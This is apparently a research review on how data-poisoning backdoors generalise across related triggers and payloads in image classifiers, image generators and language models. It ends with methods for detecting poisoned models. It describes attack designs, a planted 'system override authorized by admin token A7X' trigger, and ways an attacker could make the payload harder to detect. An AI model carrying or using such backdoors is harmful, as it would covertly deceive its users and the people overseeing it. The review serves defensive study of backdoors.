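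Later work also builds the similarity into the triggers. *IU* (2026) describes the earlier finding only as an observation that success on one class may raise success on similar ones. It then trains a network to generate triggers that reinforce one another, with stronger links between classes whose representations are closer. Such attacks show that a classifier can exploit a relation between classes when the poison reflects it, but not how far a backdoor would spread if the attacker had not built that relation into the poison.

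### Fruit labelled as horses

A semantic backdoor uses the natural content of a picture as its trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to add a pattern. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, planted such backdoors to test ways of detecting them. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as horses and ships, and added to one class all the pictures from a superclass of a related dataset, CIFAR-100. For one model, for example, they labelled pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses.

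On average, the poisoned models put 90% of the backdoor pictures in the attacker's intended class and still classified 94% of the ordinary pictures correctly. Unpoisoned models put the same backdoor pictures in that class about as often as expected by chance.

This backdoor's trigger is a category, but the result does not show generalisation from a few members to the rest. Berta and colleagues held out none of the five subclasses in a CIFAR-100 superclass. The fruit and vegetables superclass, for example, contains apples, mushrooms, oranges, pears and sweet peppers. A model that had learned separately to classify each of these as a horse would have the same success rate as one that had learned the category.

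Berta and colleagues got more informative results by showing each model the rest of CIFAR-100, none of which belonged to its backdoor. Many of the poisoned models tended to put these pictures in the poisoned class too, almost as if it had become a class for anything unfamiliar. A model poisoned with fruit might label chairs as horses, for example. The same effect occurred in classifiers trained on Imagenette (a set of ten ImageNet classes) with poison from a single additional class, so a broad trigger evidently does not require varied poison.

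This may be because the poison contained the only pictures from outside the ten classes, all with the same label. Nothing in the training data indicated that the label applied to fruit but not to chairs. The classifier also has to assign one of its ten labels to every picture, even if none fits, so some unfamiliar pictures will end up in the poisoned class by default. Even the unpoisoned models assigned many more unfamiliar pictures to some classes than to others.

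This complicates the obvious improvement to the experiment, which would be to poison a model with four kinds of fruit and vegetables and test it on the fifth. If the model labelled sweet peppers as horses, it might have learned the category, or it might label every unfamiliar object as a horse. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing it on chairs and other non-members too. Adding correctly labelled pictures from outside the category to the training data would also help, although the classifier would need an extra class for them.

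### Related prompts in image generators

A text-to-image model uses a text encoder to turn a written prompt into an internal representation, then generates a picture to match. Nightshade, a 2024 attack, poisons a concept such as "dog" with altered pictures so that the model learns to associate the word with something else. The concept's ordinary name sets off the effect, so the attack needs no secret trigger.

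Poisoning one concept in this way often damages related ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example that poisoning "dog" can also degrade pictures of wolves and puppies, and attributes this to shared structure in the space of representations. The words "wolf" and "puppy" are not spelled like "dog", so this is better evidence than the RFC triggers that the model is responding to meaning. But a degraded picture is a weaker result than a successful attack. If the poison makes the model draw cats when asked for dogs, a category rule should make it draw cats when asked for puppies, not just blurry or misshapen puppies.

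A follow-up compared related prompts with unrelated ones more systematically. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, measured how much poisoning changes the text encoder's representation of a prompt. If f(x) is the representation of prompt x, their drift score is

1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_poisoned(x)).

The score is zero if the two representations point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. In their reproduction of Nightshade, Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a model on 100 mislabelled photographs of pets. The score was highest for prompts with the poisoned word, "dog", lower for prompts about cats, and lowest for unrelated prompts. Pictures also matched their prompts less well for cats.

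The effect therefore became smaller with distance, but three groups of prompts are too few to show the shape of the decline. The poison also seems to have substituted cats for dogs. If so, the result shows that the attack disturbed its own target, but does not show what happened to wolves and puppies.

Chen and Zhu report more detailed figures for a different attack, Rickrolling, which retrains only the text encoder. The attack makes the model produce a chosen style or object when the prompt contains a character such as "6". For each style, they tested 120 prompts related to the target and 120 neutral ones, all without the trigger. For a black-and-white target, the related prompts included requests such as "a grayscale photo" of a lake.

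| Target of the attack | Mean drift of related prompts, relative to unrelated ones |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

The ratios may overstate the difference between the attacks, because the unrelated prompts hardly drifted in the black-and-white test and dividing by a small number can make a modest change look large. But the difference also appears in the pictures. After the black-and-white attack, the match between prompt and picture fell significantly more for related prompts than for unrelated ones (p < 0.001), while the dog attack produced no significant difference (p = 0.83).

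Chen and Zhu suggest that an object such as a dog occupies a compact region of representation space, so the damage stays local, while a style covers a wider region. They also argue that the dog attack did hidden damage to the most vulnerable prompts. At the 5% quantile, the match score fell by 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones. This evidence is thin, because the unrelated prompts did slightly worse at the 1% quantile, and 5% of a group of 120 prompts is only six.

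A large drift score shows that poisoning affected a concept's neighbours, but only the outputs can show whether those neighbours now trigger the attack. The black-and-white attack was supposed to make pictures black and white. Yet when users asked for black-and-white photographs without the trigger, the poisoned model often produced colour pictures, so the backdoor had not spread to these related prompts in any useful sense. Representations near the target had moved, and the model could no longer interpret them properly.

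How far the damage spreads also depends on which parts of the model the attacker changes. Chen and Zhu tested textual inversion, which trains the representation of one new word and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged. Prompts about black-and-white pictures then did about as well as unrelated ones. The design almost guarantees this, because an unchanged encoder represents a prompt without the new word exactly as before. If the attacker retrains the encoder's shared weights, an attack on one concept can affect another.

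The closest parallel to the birds in the poisoned poems is an attack on an image encoder whose target was the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. Chen and Zhu found that the representations of other birds drifted more than those of unrelated things, and even slightly more than those of lorikeets. They explain that the attack pulls poisoned pictures towards a fixed point near the lorikeets, which distorts the region around it. The test does not show whether the effect extends to similar animals that are not birds.

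### The gap between trained and unseen triggers

Most of these studies report the success of an attack without comparing trained triggers with unseen ones. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for this comparison, the trigger generalisation gap. It is the success rate of the trained trigger minus the average success rate of a family of triggers that never appeared in training, or zero if the unseen triggers do better. In image classifiers, they found a small gap for trigger families they had chosen for having internal representations close to the trained trigger's.

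As with near-trigger accuracy, the result depends largely on which triggers the evaluator chooses. For Lelle's RFC trigger, the gap after 50 poisoned examples would be 4 percentage points for other RFC citations but 83 points for other technical authorities with a section number. A small gap for a family selected by representation shows that unseen triggers can work, but it is weak evidence of how many of the triggers a person considers related would work.

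The gap in success rate between trained and unseen triggers can also be small because the backdoor is weak. If the trained trigger works 10% of the time, the gap cannot exceed 10 points even if unseen triggers never work. An evaluator should therefore report both success rates along with the gap. In the experiments of Berta and colleagues, the trained triggers would be four of the five subclasses and the unseen trigger the fifth.

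### What carries over to language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so these experiments test which inputs set off a backdoor but not how varied its payload is. Even in the attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the trigger specified the label, whereas a poisoned language model chooses a year for each poem itself. Image generators can also vary what they add. If an attacker trained one to add an eagle, a parrot or a swan to its landscapes, researchers could count any herons in its pictures, just as Sun and colleagues counted years in poems. The studies of Nightshade and Rickrolling instead looked for damage to related prompts.

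The training also differs. Schneider and colleagues trained their classifiers from scratch on poisoned data, whereas the language models in *PoisonForge* had already learned about birds and countries before they saw any poison. Schneider and colleagues note that the effect on large pretrained models fine-tuned on poisoned data needs more research. The results for text encoders are more relevant, because a text encoder is a model of language and the attackers fine-tuned it after its original training. However, it represents short captions and does not write text.

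Measuring internal distances should carry over more easily, since language models also represent words as lists of numbers. After poisoning a model with eagles, parrots and swans, an evaluator could rank other animals by how close their representations in the clean model are to those three, then plot the poison's effect on each animal against this distance. The effect should fall steadily with distance if the model responds to similarity, but drop sharply where the birds end if it has learned a category rule.

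## Why a few examples might teach a general rule

Ten poems about eagles, parrots and swans fit two rules equally well: "mention one of these three birds" and "mention any bird". The data alone therefore don't determine which rule a model will learn. People face the same problem, and often generalise sensibly from a few examples. Cognitive scientists have studied this and worked out what an ideal learner should conclude.

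### How an ideal learner compares a small set with a large one

In the Bayesian account of generalisation, a learner trying to identify an unknown set gives each possible set a prior probability and updates these probabilities as it sees examples. The probability that herons belong to the unknown set is then the sum of the updated probabilities of all the sets that contain herons.

The account usually assumes that each example is a random draw from the true set, with every member equally likely. If the set has k members, a particular example has a probability of 1/k, and n independent examples have a probability of (1/k)^n. For a larger set with L members, the probability is (1/L)^n. If both sets contain all the examples, the evidence favours the smaller one by a factor of

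(1/k)^n ÷ (1/L)^n = (L/k)^n.

Suppose the choice is between a set of three birds and a set of 22. One example favours the small set by a factor of about 7, and ten examples favour it by a factor of about 450 million. If any of the 22 birds would do, it would be a strange coincidence for ten poems to use only three of them.

This preference for small sets depends on how the examples are chosen. If someone picked birds without regard to the rule and then told the learner which ones fitted it, every set consistent with the answers would explain them equally well, and small sets would have no advantage. An attacker picks examples from the intended category, so poisoning is more like drawing at random from that category, although the draws may be uneven.

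### The odds for years, countries, birds and singers

Sun and colleagues do not analyse their poems in this way, but their published counts are enough for an illustration. Each poisoned poem used a single entity, so n is 10. Suppose the learner gives a prior probability of one half to the whole lexicon and one half to the hypothesis that only some k of its members belong, where k is the number of distinct members in the poison. It has to divide the second half among all the possible sets of k members, of which there are C(L, k). The odds in favour of the set that contains only the seen members are then

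(L/k)^n ÷ C(L, k).

For years, L is 56 and k is 7, so the evidence favours the seven seen years by a factor of 8^10, or about 1.07 billion. But there are about 232 million ways to choose seven years from 56, which reduces the odds to 4.6 to 1.

| Category | Members in the lexicon (L) | Distinct members in the poison (k) | Odds for only the seen members | Observed ASR in category mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
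| Years | 56 | 7 | 4.6 to 1 | 77.9% |
| Countries | 7 | 2 | 13,000 to 1 | 59.4% |
| Birds | 22 | 3 | 290,000 to 1 | 51.4% |
| Singers | 86 | 3 | 3.7 billion to 1 | 12.7% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is lower when the case for the narrow set is stronger. Using the alternative lexicon of 80 singers would make the odds 2.2 billion to 1 and would not change the order.

Four categories can be ordered in 24 ways, so the match could easily be a coincidence. The odds also concern only generalisation, which the success rate does not measure by itself. Relative to its highest expected value, the novelty rate is higher for birds than for countries, the opposite of what the odds predict. Years still come first and singers last.

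The odds for years are so close to even that a small change in the assumptions reverses them. If the learner didn't know the size of the narrow set and also had to divide its prior among all sizes from 1 to 55, the odds would be about 12 to 1 in favour of the whole lexicon. The narrow set would still be far ahead for the other three categories.

### Too few singers in the poison?

Sun and colleagues blame the size of the singer category and the varied tokens in singers' names. The calculation suggests another explanation, that the poison contained only three different singers but seven different years. The next table shows how the odds would change with the number of distinct category members in ten poisoned poems.

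| Distinct members in ten poems | Singers | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 billion to 1 for the seen members | 190 million to 1 for the seen members |
| 5 | 65,000 to 1 for the seen members | 8,100 to 1 for the seen members |
| 7 | 15 to 1 for the seen members | 4.6 to 1 for the seen members |
| 10 | 1,600 to 1 for the whole lexicon | 1,200 to 1 for the whole lexicon |

With seven names, the odds for singers would be close to those for years. With only three years, the ideal learner would be almost certain that no other years belonged. Variety matters so much because it reduces the number of poems that repeat a member from another poem. When the lexicon is large, the odds are roughly proportional to L^(n − k), where n − k is the number of these repeats. It was seven for singers and three for years.

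The size of the category matters too. The poison contained three birds and three singers, yet the odds for singers are about 12,500 times higher because the lexicon is larger. This agrees with the part of the researchers' explanation about size. The calculation can't test the part about tokens because it treats all names as equally easy to learn.

Low variety doesn't seem to prevent generalisation by itself, since the models wrote the names of many unseen birds after training on only three. A large category plausibly needs more variety than a small one, and the singer examples had little variety for a large category.

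The lack of variety came from GPT-4o, which wrote the poisoned poems. Ten uniformly random draws from each lexicon would produce about nine different years, five or six countries, eight birds and nine or ten singers. GPT-4o used seven years, two countries, three birds and three singers. When it revised a poem, its instructions allowed it to switch to another member that fitted more naturally, but didn't encourage it to vary the members across poems. An attacker could easily assign a different singer to each poem, so the 12.7% success rate may greatly understate how well a category attack with names can work.

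A direct test would train each model on a set of ten poems, varying the number of different singers across sets (one, three, five, seven or ten) and keeping the total number of mentions fixed. If lack of variety is the main obstacle, models trained on more singers should produce unseen names more often. The overall success rate might rise less, or even fall, because each seen name would appear in fewer poems and the model would learn it less well. Evaluators would therefore need to count seen and unseen names separately.

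### How fine-tuning differs from ideal inference

Taken literally, the odds are badly wrong. A learner that followed them would give the whole bird lexicon a probability of about 1 in 290,000, so it would almost never write the name of an unseen bird. The most likely reason for the error is the model's prior. A huge number of pretraining texts treat birds as a group, but few, if any, group eagles, parrots and swans while excluding all other birds. The model should therefore start with a strong bias towards the familiar category.

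Suppose pretraining makes the whole category a million times more probable than the equal prior does. The odds then favour the category by about 76 to 1 for countries, 3.4 to 1 for birds and far more for years, but for singers they still favour the seen names by 3,700 to 1. Any factor between about 290,000 and 3.7 billion gives the same split. This is close to what the experiment found, but the factor could be chosen to fit the results, and there is no reason it should be the same for every category. Pretraining may well give a model a clearer representation of "Central American countries" than of "male pop singers".

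It is also unclear what counts as an example, because Sun and colleagues trained each model on every poisoned poem six times. An ideal learner would ignore the repetitions, because rereading a poem provides no new evidence, but gradient descent, the training procedure, adjusts the model's weights each time. If the models had counted every repetition as new evidence, giving 60 independent examples, the odds for the seven seen years would have exceeded 10^45 to 1. The models wrote many unseen years, so they can't have been learning in that way.

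Lelle's experiment with RFC citations is also hard to reconcile with the ideal learner. All the poisoned examples contained the same citation, so an ideal learner that saw more of them should have become more confident that only that citation triggered the backdoor. Instead, other RFC citations triggered it more often as the number of poisoned examples grew.

Finally, language models usually sample unevenly, so the examples they write can cover only a few members of a broad category. A learner that took this into account would treat three singers in ten poems as weaker evidence for a narrow rule. The calculation is most useful for predicting the direction in which variety should change the results, and much less useful for predicting how often a model will write an unseen name.

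### New properties spread to related entities

Psychologists test how people generalise within a category by teaching them a new fact about one member and seeing which other members they apply it to. Someone who learns that robins have a certain kind of bone will think sparrows are more likely than whales to have it. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models generalise in the same way when they learn a new fact through ordinary training.

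The researchers used nonsense words for eight entities and all their properties, so the models had no earlier knowledge of them. The entities formed a tree with two groups of four, each divided into two pairs. Members of a group shared some properties, and members of a pair shared additional ones. The researchers turned these facts into sentences and mixed them into the continued pretraining of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. These sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

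The training text gave one extra property to a single entity and never mentioned it with the other member of its pair. The researchers then measured how probable the model considered this property for that other member. For comparison, they used extra properties that had appeared only with entities outside the pair. If E is the tested entity, P the property of its partner and C a property from outside the pair, the advantage is

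log p(P | E) − log p(C | E),

averaged over different sentences and different properties C.

The models gave the highest probability to the facts they had trained on, then to the partner's properties, and clearly less to the properties of more distant entities. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training data, so that nothing indicated which entities belonged together, the difference between partners and distant entities disappeared. They also generated new words for each of three runs and assigned them to the tree afresh, so similar spelling is unlikely to explain the result. This makes the experiment better evidence of a category rule than the RFC experiments.

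The experiment is evidence about triggers rather than payloads, because the entity is in the input. An example of this kind of generalisation would be a model poisoned to insult one politician that also insults another from the same party. The experiment also used far more than a few examples, because the sentences appeared in every batch for 5,000 training steps.

Another part of the study resembles poisoning more closely, because the models had already learned the categories. Sobotka and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on only the shared properties, then stated the extra properties in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models again preferred the partner's property to those of more distant entities. So a model can use a category it learned earlier to extend a new fact to other entities, although here the new fact came from the prompt and did not change the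 weights.

Models with more pretraining before the new entities were introduced generally showed a larger advantage, which fits the idea that pretraining supplies a useful prior. With the same amount of new data, larger models showed a smaller advantage. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models have less need for the categories because they can store each fact quickly. Consistent with this, larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster.

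If the same applies to fine-tuning, larger poisoned models should repeat the seen entities more and generalise less. The weak relationship between size and attack success in *PoisonForge* isn't enough to test this, because an attack can succeed whether the model repeats seen entities or generalises to unseen ones. A simple test would be to compare the share of unseen entities in the outputs of Qwen-2 models of different sizes.

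Earlier studies used real categories. According to Sobotka and colleagues, Misra and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to answer yes/no questions about properties and found that the models extended new properties along taxonomic lines. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) examined how models extend a property from a category, such as birds, to a member, such as sparrows. Models were most likely to do this when the two were both taxonomically related and very similar.

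This suggests that a language model may use both a category rule and similarity to the examples. A model poisoned with examples of eagles and parrots might then write about herons often, penguins rarely and bats hardly at all. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) draws on the finding that people extend a property to all birds more readily when they learn it about robins than about penguins. Poison with typical members might therefore teach a category better than poison with unusual ones, even if both contain the same number of distinct members.

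### Fine-tuning on 200 names

Models can sometimes generalise from examples of people's names. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tried to make models less repetitive when users ask for something random. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-7B answered a request for a random English first name with "Anya" about 40% of the time. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on 200 names from records of babies born in the United States, then asked each model for a name 1,000 times.

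| Model | Different names before fine-tuning | Different names after fine-tuning | Minimum number absent from the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 170 | 442 | 242 |
| Llama-2-13B | 129 | 490 | 290 |
| Mistral-7B | 225 | 479 | 279 |

The last column is the number after fine-tuning minus 200. Zhang and colleagues also report that most of the outputs were names outside the fine-tuning set. Sun and colleagues did not report this share for their poems.

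Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have reduced its training loss by writing only the 200 names. Early stopping may have helped prevent this. They trained for at most 50 steps and, where they could not list all valid answers, stopped once the loss was within 20% of its minimum.

These results weaken the claim that names are too varied for a model to generalise, but the setup differs from the poisoning experiment in two important ways. The prompt specified an English first name, so the model did not need to infer the category from the examples. A first name is also shorter than a singer's full name and doesn't have to belong to a famous person. One could make the two experiments more alike by fine-tuning on 200 singers with a prompt that names the category, then reducing the number of singers, and finally removing the category from the prompt.

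Zhang and colleagues also found that models can learn to vary their answers in general. They fine-tuned models on five of six kinds of request, which included countries, fruits and occupations, then tested them on the sixth. Answers to the sixth kind also became more varied, although for countries and fruits they remained clearly less varied than when training had included those requests.

The low variety in the poisoned examples may therefore also have taught the model to repeat names. Poems that keep naming the same three singers could train a model to reuse a few names, whereas poems with seven different years could train it to vary the year. A model might have learned that any male pop singer fits and still have repeated a few names because its examples did. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to unseen singers and to other famous people could distinguish this from a failure to learn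 the category.

### New facts that appear in the wrong place

A model can also learn to use the same word in more contexts than its training examples covered. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short texts that ended in one of twelve keywords, including "vermilion", "Guatemala" and "electrician". One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

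The researchers ran a separate experiment for each of 1,320 texts. They measured how far a keyword spread by dividing its probability after training by its probability before, averaged over unrelated sentences on the same theme. A text about a colour affected sentences about colours much more than sentences about countries or jobs. The new behaviour therefore spread beyond the original context but largely stayed within one theme.

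The best predictor of the spread was how surprising the keyword was in its text. If the model gave the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training on the text, the keyword tended to spread to other sentences, while more predictable keywords spread very little. This pattern appeared after the model had processed a text only three times. To test whether surprise helped cause the spread, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues rewrote some of the texts so that they led up to the keyword more gradually. This reduced the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama.

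These findings could help explain why the poisoned models rarely wrote the payload outside the target task. *PoisonForge* used a second model to select poems in which the entity fitted naturally and so should have been less surprising. This idea could be tested by training models on either natural or awkward poems and comparing how often they write the payload in other tasks.

The experiments provide little evidence about unseen members of a category, because the researchers tracked only the keyword they had trained on. They did not report whether training on "Guatemala" also made "Honduras" more likely, although they suggest extending the measure to related terms. The existing design would suit such a test well, because it compares probabilities after training with a baseline from before training.

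Their results show that memorising a text and spreading its keyword are partly separate. In PaLM 2, the two increased together during the first few training steps, but in Gemma and Llama they did not. When the researchers discarded the largest 8% of the changes to PaLM 2's weights, the model still remembered the texts, but the spread fell by a median of 96%. A model can therefore store the same examples in ways that generalise very differently.

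### When the general solution becomes cheaper

Experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, suggest why variety in the training tasks could favour a general solution. Researchers train such a network on many related tasks, such as predicting numbers from different linear equations. The network can either memorise the training tasks and identify which one it has been given, or learn a method that also solves new tasks.

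*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) studies whether a simplified transformer memorises its training tasks or generalises to new ones. It compares the model's error on new tasks with its error on tasks like those in training. A large gap indicates that the model depends on the tasks it has seen. The gap shrinks as the number of different training tasks grows relative to the number of input dimensions. Earlier simulations had shown a similar change from memorising to generalising.

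*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares the losses of four idealised predictors, some of which memorise the training tasks. As the training data become more diverse, one of the memorising predictors gets worse until a generalising predictor outperforms it. Longer sequences have a similar effect because they give the generalising predictor more data to estimate from.

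Some solutions may be easier for a network to learn than others, so which one it learns doesn't depend only on loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) treats the trained network as a compromise between how well a solution fits the data and how complex it is. The Bayesian odds for the poems have the same form. Choosing evenly among seven years instead of 56 lowers a model's loss by three bits per poem, or 30 bits over ten poems. Specifying which seven years to use takes about 27.8 bits. The difference of 2.2 bits corresponds to odds of 4.6 to 1. For singers, memorising reduces the loss by about 48 bits and takes only 17 bits to specify.

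It is hard to know how complex a solution is for a real network. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* measures complexity by the compressed size of the code that implements each solution. In some tests with linear equations, the code for memorising was about the same size as the code for generalising, yet the transformer strongly tended to memorise when there were few tasks. The researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising code by five to get good predictions, and even then the predictions underestimated memorisation in some cases. Storing a few items was apparently much easier for the network than the length of the code implied.

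If a few items are also easy to store during fine-tuning, a model should easily memorise three singers, so generalising from three birds needs another explanation. Pretraining could provide one by making the general rule easy to learn as well. The small transformers had to learn their general method from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model already represents birds as a group and may need only a small change to write about them more often. The results on task diversity therefore support the prediction that variety helps, but they can't show whether three, seven or fifty different singers would be enough.

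## What generalisation means for finding a poisoned model

If a poisoned model keeps writing one memorised string, anyone can find the string by comparing word counts in its outputs with those in a clean model's. If it has instead learned a category, the payload is spread over many different words, each of which may be too rare to notice.

### One repeated string or many rare ones

After category-mode training, the average model wrote a listed year in about 390 of its 500 poems. Suppose all 390 contained 1997. The year would then be in 78% of the poems, and a defender who ranked words by how much more often this model used them than a clean model did would find it near the top. Sun and colleagues observed an average of 39 different years. If the model used 39 years equally often, each would appear in about ten poems, or 2% of the total.

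A defender who doesn't know the payload has to compare thousands of words, so a year that appears in ten of the poisoned model's poems and none of the clean model's might look suspicious but could be there by chance. If both models used a word equally often, all ten occurrences would come from the poisoned model only about once in 1,000 times, but among thousands of words, a few may differ this much. With the usual statistical correction for testing 5,000 words, a word would need to appear in at least 17 of the poisoned model's poems and none of the clean model's to count as significant. Counting all the years together avoids this problem. Even if the clean model put a year in 50 poems, a rise to 390 in the poisoned model would be unmistakable.

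A payload spreads more thinly in some categories than in others. The next table shows the average number of successful poems per distinct member, assuming one member per poem.

| Category | Poems with a listed member | Distinct members | Average poems per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | About 390 | 39 | 10 |
| Birds | About 257 | 12 | 21 |
| Countries | About 297 | 5 | 59 |
| Singers | About 64 | 7 | 9 |

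Central America has only seven countries, so a successful attack using this category has to repeat some of them often, and a search for single words would probably find them. The average for singers is low because the attack rarely worked. The real counts were uneven, so common years such as 2008 would be easier to find than a year with the average count, and rarer years would be harder.

The defender also needs to count each task separately, because the poison rarely affected other tasks. If poems were one of 51 equally common tasks, the 78% rate would shrink to about 1.5% of all outputs, and each of the 39 years would appear in about one output in 2,550.

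The same applies to a search of the training data. A fixed word that appears in all ten poisoned poems is easy to spot. In category mode, each year appears in only one or two of the poems, but all ten contain a year, so counting examples by task and category would reveal the pattern. It would be harder to see if the dataset also contained several hundred clean poems. Deleting every example that mentions a suspected entity may not be enough either, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoning that can survive this kind of filtering.

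Sun and colleagues could count by category because they had chosen the categories themselves. A defender has to guess which list to search for, but can search the same stored outputs for many lists, such as years, birds and countries. The list can also be broader than the attacker's. If an attack adds Central American countries to poems, a list of all countries could detect it, though a list of birds would not. For example, if a clean model mentioned some country in 30% of its poems, and the poison added a Central American country to 59% of the others, the share of poems mentioning a country would rise to 71%.

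Some traces of poisoning don't depend on which member of the category the model writes. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B on poems with the payload in the first fifth of the text, the model first mentioned it 23% to 38% of the way through on average. When the payload was in the last fifth, the first mention came 54% to 70% of the way through. These models wrote a fixed word. If a category attack had the same effect, years would cluster in one part of the poem even if each individual year was rare. An attacker could avoid this by varying the payload's position in the training poems.

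### Why ordinary tests miss the poison

General capability benchmarks are little help in finding a poisoned model. Sun and colleagues compared the twelve original models with poisoned versions on three multiple-choice benchmarks covering academic knowledge, common sense and science. Scores rose in 16 of the 36 comparisons, and the largest change was an improvement of 3.4 percentage points. They tested only models that had learned to write 1997, not models in category mode. The results for category mode would probably be similar, because the benchmarks contain no requests for poems and so don't meet the condition for the payload.

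A test on the model's own task can miss a backdoor too. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the classifier trained with 50 poisoned examples made only one more mistake on 116 ordinary test prompts than the unpoisoned one did.

### Testing a set of possible triggers

A defender who doesn't know the trigger phrase has to test guesses in the input. Lelle built a detector that tries 21 prefixes: the trained RFC citation, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical authorities, five random phrases and five claims of authority. It measures how often each prefix makes the model label known injections benign, then calculates two scores, the mean rate over all the prefixes and the gap between the highest rate and that mean.

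If s of the 21 prefixes always set off the backdoor and the rest never do, the mean is s/21 and the gap is 1 − s/21. A model that reacts only to its exact trigger has a mean of 5% and a gap of 95%. One that reacts to all six RFC citations has a mean of 29% and a gap of 71%. The models with 25 and 50 poisoned examples were close to this second case, with means of 30% and 32% and gaps of 70% and 68%. If a model reacted to every prefix, the gap would be zero and only the mean would reveal the backdoor.

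Lelle tested the detector on four clean models and 30 poisoned ones, trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. To see how much the detector depended on guessing the trigger, Lelle first removed the exact trigger and then every RFC citation. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The last column shows how many poisoned models scored higher than all four clean models.

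| Prefixes | Score | AUC | Poisoned models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | Gap or mean | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the exact trigger | Gap or mean | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | Gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| 15, without any RFC citation | Mean | 0.925 | 26 of 30 (87%) |

Removing the exact trigger from the set of prefixes didn't affect detection because the models also reacted to other RFC citations. If they had memorised the exact string, the remaining prefixes would not have revealed the backdoor. Lelle concludes that any one RFC citation would be enough to find such a backdoor, but the experiment doesn't test this because the reduced set still contained five.

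Without RFC citations, the detector missed only models trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples. Their backdoors were weak, with average success rates of 31% to 56% on the trained trigger. The detector found every model trained with 20 or more poisoned examples, mainly because strongly poisoned models reacted slightly to citations of other technical authorities.

### Four clean models are too few

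The claim that the detector raises no false alarms is weak. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean models, so none of them could exceed it. A fifth clean model from the same population would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than the other four. Clean models trained with other settings might vary more.

The threshold for the gap was only 2.5 percentage points. Each prefix was tested on 60 injections, so a clean model could cross the threshold by missing two of them with one prefix. In a later test with 45 prefixes, a clean model had a gap of 3.1 points. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more poisoned models. At 10 points, the detector would have found only about 80% of them, even with the five other RFC citations in the set.

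The same thresholds correctly classified seven versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and four of Llama 3.2 1B. This suggests that the method can work on other models, but each group contained only one clean model, so the results hardly improve the estimate of the false alarm rate.

### Guessing the right neighbourhood

Generalisation therefore helps a defender whose guesses fall within the range of inputs the model has learned to react to. That range may not match a category a person would choose. The two Llama models with strong backdoors reacted to the opening token "per". Removing every RFC citation from the test barely changed their scores, because nine of the 25 remaining prefixes still began with that token. A defender could have found the backdoor while misunderstanding its trigger.

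By contrast, the gap could not distinguish models poisoned with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X" from a clean model once Lelle removed this phrase, its close variants and the RFC citations from the prefixes. The three poisoned models had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the clean model, even though the remaining prefixes included related claims of authority. The mean did slightly better, with two of the poisoned models above the threshold and one right on it. In the same test, these models followed their exact trigger between 72% and 90% of the time, so the detector failed because of the choice of prefixes rather than because the backdoors were weak.

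A wrong guess about the trigger also takes more compute than a wrong guess about the payload. A defender can search stored poems for another category without running the model again, but has to run the model to test each new prefix. Testing 21 prefixes on 60 injections takes 1,260 runs.

An automatic search could reduce the need to guess a category. In a small trial, Lelle generated 64 random six-token prefixes and improved them by changing one token at a time. The best prefixes separated three clean models from three trained with 15 poisoned examples. A model that reacts to many related inputs should be easier to find this way, because the search can succeed with any of them. But the trial was too small to show how well the method works, and Lelle did not run it on the models with the "system override" trigger.

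### Signs inside the model

Lelle also looked for signs of poisoning in the LoRA weights, which requires no guess about the trigger. LoRA had changed 196 matrices in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Lelle calculated the typical size of the change to each matrix, then measured how much this size varied across the matrices. It varied more in all 30 poisoned models than in any of the four clean ones, so this method also detected the models that the prefixes had missed.

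It did not work as well elsewhere. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC fell to 0.645, where 0.5 is chance, when comparing 19 poisoned models with four clean ones. The random seed used in training affected the weights more than the poison did. For Llama 3.2 1B, the AUC was only 0.556, although four other statistics, including the average size of the changes, perfectly separated three poisoned models from three clean ones. That separation is weak evidence, because any one statistic has a one-in-20 chance of placing all three poisoned models above the clean ones by luck, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

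Lelle suggests that a narrow trigger concentrates the changes in a few matrices, as in the smaller Qwen model, while a broad one spreads them more evenly, as in Llama. If so, defenders might be able to tell from the weights how far a trigger generalises before they have found the trigger. But these models differ in many other ways, so a better test would compare narrow and broad backdoors in the same model.

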